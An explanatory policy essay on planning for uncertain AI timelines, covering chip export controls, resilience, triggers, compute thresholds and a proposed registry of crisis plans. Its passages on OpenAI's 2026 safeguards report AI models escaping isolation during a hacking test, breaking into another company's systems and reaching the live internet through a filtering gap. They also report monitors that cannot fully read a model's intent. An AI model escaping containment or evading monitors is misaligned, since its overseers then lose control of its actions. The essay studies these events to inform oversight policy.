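The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to Fist and colleagues, American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and their models are about eight months ahead. Fist and colleagues believe tighter controls, together with measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, could extend the lead to more than two years. If a takeoff lasted 18 months, a lead that long could give the United States time to slow down without being overtaken.

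The controls could have the opposite effect over a longer period. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that by 2035 they may have helped China get ahead, because they give it a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

Suppose the controls help the United States until January 2033 and hurt it afterwards. Kokotajlo's January curve gave a 63 percent chance that AI would match top experts while the controls were still helping. On Ord's distribution for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038, the chance of arrival in that period is below 50 percent. Two officials who agree about how the controls work could therefore disagree about whether to have them.

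The date of the reversal is also uncertain. Controls on chips give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, but controls on chipmaking machines stop them from supplying it. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and attribute the gap to the controls on machines. The allied advantage in computing power used is only about tenfold, because China can still buy some American chips, smuggle others, have foreign factories make them through intermediaries, and rent computing power abroad. So a government worried about 2035 has more reason to restrict the machines than the chips.

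### Is it worse to prepare too late than too early?

People often argue that being unprepared for transformative AI does more harm than preparing too soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and the government has no evaluators and no plan, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials will have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, the government will have paid early for experts it could use anyway.

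Sarma and colleagues also give arguments against this. Money and staff devoted to a speculative danger cannot go to present problems or to spreading useful AI. Rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. If a safety rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Restrictions on open models could concentrate power in a few companies and take useful tools away from people who defend computer networks.

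Officials tend to underestimate these losses because they are hard to see. No one can count the medicines that researchers never looked for, while voters will notice a disaster caused by a dangerous system.

The argument can also justify almost any amount of spending. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a programme that lowered its probability by one in a million would be worth $100 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the sponsor of any $100 million programme could claim to have achieved it.

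Fist and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest five tests that would make this harder. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
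- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse

The third test is the most useful check, because a sponsor cannot pass it by pointing to a catastrophe.

On security, Sarma and colleagues think officials preparing for dangerous AI abilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because hiring evaluators too early would do far less harm than being caught unprepared. This reasoning does not justify starting every restriction early, because the costs of some add up over a long wait. A licensing law that cost the economy $10 billion a year would cost $40 billion if human-level AI arrived in four years, but $240 billion if it took 24. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap to maintain or useful in the meantime.

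### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord advises planning for the whole range of dates. A minister who waits for the uncertainty to disappear will probably wait until human-level AI arrives, when only the bluntest responses are left.

Ord recommends that governments hedge towards early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for AI that comes soon and extra work on that possibility does more good. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20 percent, but each pound spent preparing for it would do three times as much good as a pound spent preparing for late arrival. The weights are then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. A government that divided its budget in proportion to these weights would spend 43 percent on early arrival instead of 20 percent.

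A hedged plan can still include slow projects. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book would be worthless should AI arrive first, it still has about 80 percent of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

A government can use the same calculation. Suppose a five-year programme to train AI evaluators would be worth 100 if it finished in time, and short courses would be worth 70 almost immediately. On Ord's estimate, the long programme has an 80% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 80 and it is the better choice. If trainees could do useful work before they finished, so that a programme overtaken by AI kept half its value, the expected value would be 90.

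Whether a long project is a better choice than a quick one depends on the forecast. If the long project has a 20 percent chance of finishing too late to be of any value, it has to be 1.25 times as valuable as the quick one if it finishes in time. With a 50 percent chance it has to be twice as valuable, and with a 65 percent chance almost three times. In his January forecast, Kokotajlo already put the chance of AI that matches top experts arriving within five years at 50 percent or more.

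Ord's second reason to favour quick projects is that few people work on AI safety and governance now, so each one can achieve more than they could later. If that raised the value of the short courses from 70 points to 91, they would be better than the 80-point programme. But he guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

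Some slow projects have been very successful. When Ord first met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of specialists, and governments compete for their advice.

If human-level AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry, unemployment may be above 10 percent, and voters may want rules that no legislature would pass today. Ord therefore advises against relying too heavily on plans that fit only today's companies and politicians. For example, a law that defined the most capable systems by naming their current developers could be useless within a few years.

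### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on extinction probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they respond to the uncertainty by proposing resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the overall approach to catastrophic risk. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means stopping dangerous AI abilities from spreading.

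Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the basic techniques are well known and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models, then on ordinary access to closed ones, and perhaps on what researchers may publish. If nonproliferation were the main defence, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

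They call export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but they do not consider them an effective way to keep dangerous abilities from becoming widely available.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at distributing repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and they expect AI to cause a difficult period too. They want help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that cannot defend themselves.

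They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can make an attack harder without restricting AI, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

Biology is a harder case than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can provide, while defenders mainly need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take years to build. If so, AI will help attackers sooner than defenders, and restricting access to a model for even a few months could be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so the two approaches are compatible. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which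 left defenders about four months to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, several agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and companies to act. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and voters may like seeing the companies that created the risk bear the cost. This explanation is plausible, but it also counts against their proposal, since a government that coordinates badly may not deliver resilience in time.

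Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They classify views of AI by two questions, whether AI could transform society and whether slow-moving institutions will limit its effects. Many heads of AI companies believe AI could transform society but ignore the institutional limits. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of the status quo recognise the limits but treat existing institutions as fixed. The three answer yes to both questions and want to reform the institutions.

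Preparing for AI includes planning for its benefits. If AI discovers drugs faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years, so one question is how regulators could test drugs more quickly and efficiently. Such a reform would help patients whether an AI system or a human chemist found the drug, so, like better cyber defences, it is worth making whatever the timeline.

The new essay also takes rapid progress more seriously. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a fast takeoff. They still expect institutions to set the pace of change, but Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and see making AI share its makers' goals as only one defence among several.

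### "No-regrets" lists and the rideout strategy

About 80 people from government, research and industry met in the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss what the government could do without a confident forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists six options based on the meeting:

1. Define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on signs that it is approaching.
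2. Build the government's own ability to test AI and set safety standards.
3. Rehearse crises and prepare plans for them.
4. Set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and risks.
5. Create a central office to coordinate agencies, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
6. Work more closely with allies, especially those that supply chips.

These measures would mostly help officials know more and work together. They would do little directly for a hospital with outdated software, where Narayanan and Kapoor would spend much of the money. Their proposals complement these measures, because a warning is of little use to a hospital that cannot act on it.

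"Low-regret", the term Fist and colleagues use, is more accurate than "no regrets", because the measures carry some risk. A central office could duplicate the work of existing agencies, and officials who depend on companies for information may become reluctant to regulate them.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are more concerned that the race to AGI could lead to war if governments expect the first country with it to gain a lasting advantage. Under the strategy they propose for RAND, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive the transition whoever was ahead. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

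| Proposal | Main purpose | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Limit the damage from misuse, whoever is responsible | Repairing software, screening DNA orders |
| No-regrets list (Federation of American Scientists) | Help officials see danger and respond together | Testing models, rehearsing crises |
| Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Avoid war and disaster on the way to AGI | Protecting the AI industry, countering AI-enabled weapons |

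Resilience may also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's competitive position depends on how much it gains from AI after losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains 9 and loses only 1. The first nets 6 a year and the second 8, so the second catches up in total net gains eight years after the first started.

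### Where people with opposite timelines agree

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by people from both sides of the argument about timelines. Even the *AI 2027* side agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, both sides want developers to be open about their work, independent auditors to check it, and governments to be able to track progress. They also want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and to prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored.

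People who disagree about whether a takeoff will happen can support the same measure for different reasons. Someone who expects one wants to know how much of their research AI companies have automated because it could provide the last warning, while someone who doubts it wants the same figures because they could show that the fear is exaggerated.

Agreement among experts has not been enough to get laws passed. Narayanan and Kapoor complained earlier in 2026 that they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fist and colleagues recommend in part, would require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models they use only internally.

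### Are these measures strong enough?

Measures that everyone can accept may be too weak if a takeoff is near. People choose them partly because little is lost if no takeoff happens, which tends to exclude the strongest measures. Better cyber defences might not stop a superintelligent system with hidden goals, and an evaluator who finds such a system can do little without the power to stop it. In the earlier invented example, building capacity was usually the best choice, but strict limits did much better in a takeoff.

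The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor on similar grounds. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it cannot do will no longer apply. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has the same problem. It recommends resilience and mutual promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, but it assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many uneven steps. The plan would be much less reassuring if one country pulled far ahead within months.

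One reply is that governments need the mild measures before they can use strong ones. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but argue that a targeted slowdown will be impossible without preparation. Officials would need agreed limits on risk, and staff who could tell when a company had crossed them. They would also need technology that let the United States and China check each other's use of chips without revealing secrets. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology. If it is not ready, governments may have to choose between a complete halt and no agreement at all.

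This reply is convincing only if the preparations finish in time, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many may not be ready on the shortest timelines. As Ord's hedging implies, a government can also add some measures that help only if human-level AI comes soon, and accept that it may regret them.

How long a measure takes matters as well as its cost. Within months, the government could post experts inside AI companies, require incident reports and help hospitals repair their software, but doctoral programmes and data centres that foreign inspectors can verify will take years. If AI has about an even chance of matching top experts before 2028, as the AI Futures Project's November forecast implies, the quick measures should take priority. The slow ones should also start now, because AI is about as likely to take longer.

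## Can policy be set to change as the evidence changes?

A government that starts with quick, cheap measures still has to decide when to move to stronger ones. It can make part of that decision in advance by setting triggers. A complete trigger has four parts:

- an indicator that someone measures regularly
- a threshold, the level of the indicator that matters
- a named decision-maker who must respond when the indicator reaches the threshold
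- a prepared response, with the money, staff and legal powers to carry it out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a trigger with all four. The indicator is how well a model performs in hacking tests. A model crosses the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's leaders decide what to do, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. The response is to require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

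Many proposed triggers are less complete. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event should lead planners to revise any assumption that human-level AI is far away. But a minister who adopted these triggers would still have to specify who must act and what to do.

### Matching the trigger to the policy

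Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security rules should respond to what AI has been shown to do, including in unreleased models, so government evaluators need access before release. Evaluators also need to know how well the likely targets can defend themselves, because a new hacking ability matters less if defenders can first fix the flaws it would exploit.

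Labour policy can respond to job losses, wages and productivity. A ministry that relied on AI benchmark scores instead might pay for retraining years before anyone needed it.

Economic evidence arrives slowly, however. Suppose a ministry plans to expand income support when fewer than half of the office workers displaced by AI find a new job within six months. It can't know that the threshold has been crossed until at least six months after the layoffs. If it then needs two years to pass a law and build a payment system, the first workers laid off will wait two and a half years for help. If both are already in place, they will wait a little over six months.

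Waiting for economic effects may be too slow if AI automates many kinds of office work at once. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that this approach makes sense only if disruption takes years. A ministry could therefore also track what AI can do and use that evidence to decide when to prepare, while still basing payments on economic effects.

For regular monitoring, they propose indicators in five areas:

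| Area | What to track | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Scores on tests that a model cannot pass from memory | Are current methods enough for human-level AI? |
| AI research | Share of research tasks that AI has automated | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Economy | Productivity, and use of AI beyond pilot projects | How long does a new ability take to affect the economy? |
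| Compute | Cost of training runs, and the gains from larger ones | Does more computing power still produce much better AI? |
| Security | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomous action | Can AI carry out an attack, or only explain one? |

The indicators are likely to stay useful longer than the assessments published with them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues placed AI well below experts on the FrontierMath test and thought it had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. By September, AI had almost mastered that test, and OpenAI had concluded that one of its models could break into well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

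### How early must a trigger fire?

A trigger has to fire early enough for the response to take effect. Suppose a government needs 18 months to adopt a licensing rule and wants it in force before AI reaches some dangerous level of ability, measured by its time horizon. At METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would double five times in 18 months and become 32 times as long. The threshold must therefore be one thirty-second of the dangerous level. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold, and the threshold can be about one-sixth of the dangerous level. In general:

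threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this formula to two possible danger levels, starting from the 27-hour horizon of the best public models in November 2026.

| Dangerous level | Doubling time | Threshold for an 18-month lead | When AI reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.6 months | 5.2 hours | About March 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 28 hours | December 2026 |
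| Working year (2,000 hours) | 3.6 months | 63 hours | About April 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7 months | 337 hours | About January 2029 |

If models become dangerous when they can do month-long tasks, and the fast rate continues, the government should have started last spring. The time horizon is only a proxy for danger, since being able to do long software tasks does not by itself make a model dangerous.

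Even a policy meant to follow the evidence therefore depends on a forecast. Officials need to know how fast the indicator will grow while they prepare, though not when human-level AI will arrive. If they choose the 28-hour threshold and the fast rate continues, AI will reach the month-long level about nine months after crossing the threshold, and the rule will be about nine months late. If they choose 5.2 hours and the slow rate turns out to be right, the rule will be ready 17 months early. They have to weigh the risk of nine months without protection against the risk of 17 months of unnecessary restrictions.

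Policymakers can also rely less on the forecast by shortening the lead time. If the law, staff and tests were ready and the rule could take effect in three months, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold in that time at the fast rate and 1.3-fold at the slow one. The disagreement about the doubling time would then hardly affect the threshold.

Infrequent measurement has the opposite effect. At the fast rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so AI could be just below the threshold at one annual review and far above it at the next. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

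### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, both use training compute as an indicator. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

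Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so compute can give an earlier warning than any test of the finished model. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but regulators can use it to decide which models to test.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways, so a law that relies on one could end up covering many harmless models and missing a dangerous one. First, the compute used for the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would pass California's threshold 15 to 20 months after Europe's, and ordinary models would follow later. Second, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today will require 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below both thresholds.

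The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act of parliament, and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's AI law every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Rules for released models can also miss dangers inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with both laws, mainly covers models that outsiders can use. It covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 mainly involved a research model that the company did not plan to release.

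### How OpenAI's triggers worked in 2026

Companies have also set thresholds for what their models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine companies' policies in 2025, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best-documented test of such thresholds so far.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July | During a hacking evaluation, models escaped isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company | OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet |
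| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level | It halted Astra work that lacked extra security and monitoring |
| 18 August | OpenAI reported on its response to both events | It disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level | It required stronger safeguards |
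| 20 September | An AI agent in training reached the live internet | It stopped the run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |

The Critical threshold worked best in August, when OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the danger. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed 25 days later that the model had crossed the threshold. A rule that required proof would have left Astra under weaker controls until then.

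The threshold gave no warning of the July break-in. According to Constantin, OpenAI had rated every model before Astra at "High", one level below Critical. The company had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The threshold measured only the models' skill, but the danger also depended on the conditions of the test.

OpenAI's September pause depended on a safety case rather than a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that the company had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model found a gap in the network's filtering and contacted a public chatbot. Because the first assumption had failed, OpenAI could no longer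 rely on the safety case.

Regulators could use this kind of trigger more widely. A developer would list the assumptions behind its permission to train a model, and would have to stop if one proved false. Nobody would have to guess in advance which level of ability was dangerous. But the trigger fires only after a safeguard has failed and the developer has noticed, so other safeguards would have to limit the damage.

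In September, OpenAI noticed the problem quickly but took longer to stop the run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November account of its safety measures, states that OpenAI detected the problem within 15 minutes and began human review three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a stricter rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary, under which staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied to this run, OpenAI missed its own deadline by well over an hour.

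OpenAI took even longer to decide on the wider pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that decision to 25 September, five days after the incident, although OpenAI later dated the whole pause from 20 September.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current system. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control fails, the models stop too. Someone still has to give the order, so a faster control does not prevent delays in deciding to use it.

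Monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, by OpenAI's estimate. Part of the monitoring system reads the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reveal what the model is trying to do.

### Acting on unclear evidence

Early evidence of a danger is often ambiguous, and by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

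Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An early test flags 8 of those 10, but also flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. Only 8 of the 26 flagged models, or 31 percent, are dangerous. A government that banned all 26 would mostly be banning safe models, but ignoring the test would let all 10 dangerous ones through.

The government could instead delay the 26 models for a month and test them again. If the second test flags nine-tenths of the dangerous models and one-tenth of the safe ones, it will flag about nine models, of which about seven are dangerous. A second flag is therefore much better evidence for a strict response. However, this approach would delay 18 safe models and still miss nearly three of the 10 dangerous ones.

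Matching the strictness of the response to the strength of the evidence therefore reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it. This approach helps least when failing to catch one dangerous model could cause a permanent catastrophe, or when the danger grows faster than anyone can test for it. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that too many false alarms can also weaken the system, because people stop believing the warnings and press for looser standards.

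OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, so the company can't use it to distinguish Astra from a much more dangerous successor. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework. A government could avoid this problem by giving every threshold an expiry date and requiring evaluators to propose new thresholds before the best models reach the top of the scale.

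### Promises under competition

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and has the most reason to when a competitor is ahead. Mengesha points out that under Anthropic's proposals, a developer could lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without those safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint protects people less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. But if every company has such a clause, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful company.

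Companies also benefit from vague promises. If a company sets a precise trigger, regulators and competitors know what it will do, and its managers have less freedom to change course. Mengesha expects companies to resist such triggers for this reason, unless they believe the same rules will apply to everyone.

OpenAI made a similar argument for common rules in December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The test would partly use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model.

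Shared thresholds would put careful developers at less of a disadvantage, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer must do to pass it. A regulator would also need its own measurements. Otherwise the companies that gain from continuing would decide whether they had reached the point where they must stop.

### Automatic action or structured review?

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would start a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams, mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years and gained users at record speed, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that a meaningful threshold is hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute its importance once AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to organise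 regular assessments and give officials a common vocabulary, without committing governments to a particular response.

This history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it seems, because nobody had prepared a response to those milestones. When AI passed a bar exam, no official was required to act. OpenAI did have rules for a model near the Critical level, and it followed them in August.

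A review without any commitment to act can also lead to no action. In the week of OpenAI's September pause, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers. But Condon reports that Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Better indicators would not have changed that decision if Trump already saw the danger but thought keeping the lead over China mattered more.

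A government could make the review automatic while leaving some choice about the response. Once the indicator crossed the threshold, the named official would have 30 days to carry out the prepared plan or publish reasons for not doing so. This would let the official respond to unforeseen circumstances while preventing them from ignoring the warning without explanation.

Fully automatic action makes more sense when delay is dangerous and a mistake is easy to reverse. Stopping a training run meets both conditions, since researchers can usually restart it from a saved copy. A national licensing law meets neither, because it takes months to apply and companies may reorganise their work around it.

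### A registry of if-then plans

Even good triggers can produce a poor response if organisations plan separately. Suppose a cloud provider plans to shut down part of its network when an AI agent escapes, while a hospital's emergency plan relies on the same network. The shutdown could then leave the hospital unable to carry out its plan.

Mengesha, who also led the study of crisis preparedness described earlier, proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such conflicts in advance. An independent panel would choose crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts by comparing them, and would update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.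 Sensitive plans could remain confidential.

The proposal draws on experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to each player becoming less confident that the others would contribute. Companies could use the registry to learn what others intend to do, though not what level of AI is dangerous.

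Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger fired. The bond would need to be large, because a company that would lose $500 million by pausing would save money by breaking its promise and forfeiting a $50 million bond. Nobody could collect the bond without knowing that the trigger had fired, and for an unreleased model they would usually have to rely on the company to report it.

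Mengesha recognises several other ways the registry could fail. Companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or industry might persuade it to leave out inconvenient ones. Officials might mistake a complete set of documents for real preparation. Rival countries are unlikely to show each other their plans, so the registry would probably have to start within one country or between allies.

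A small version would need only a few scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. An AI agent escaping from a training environment would be a good first scenario, because OpenAI's records from September show how long each step took.
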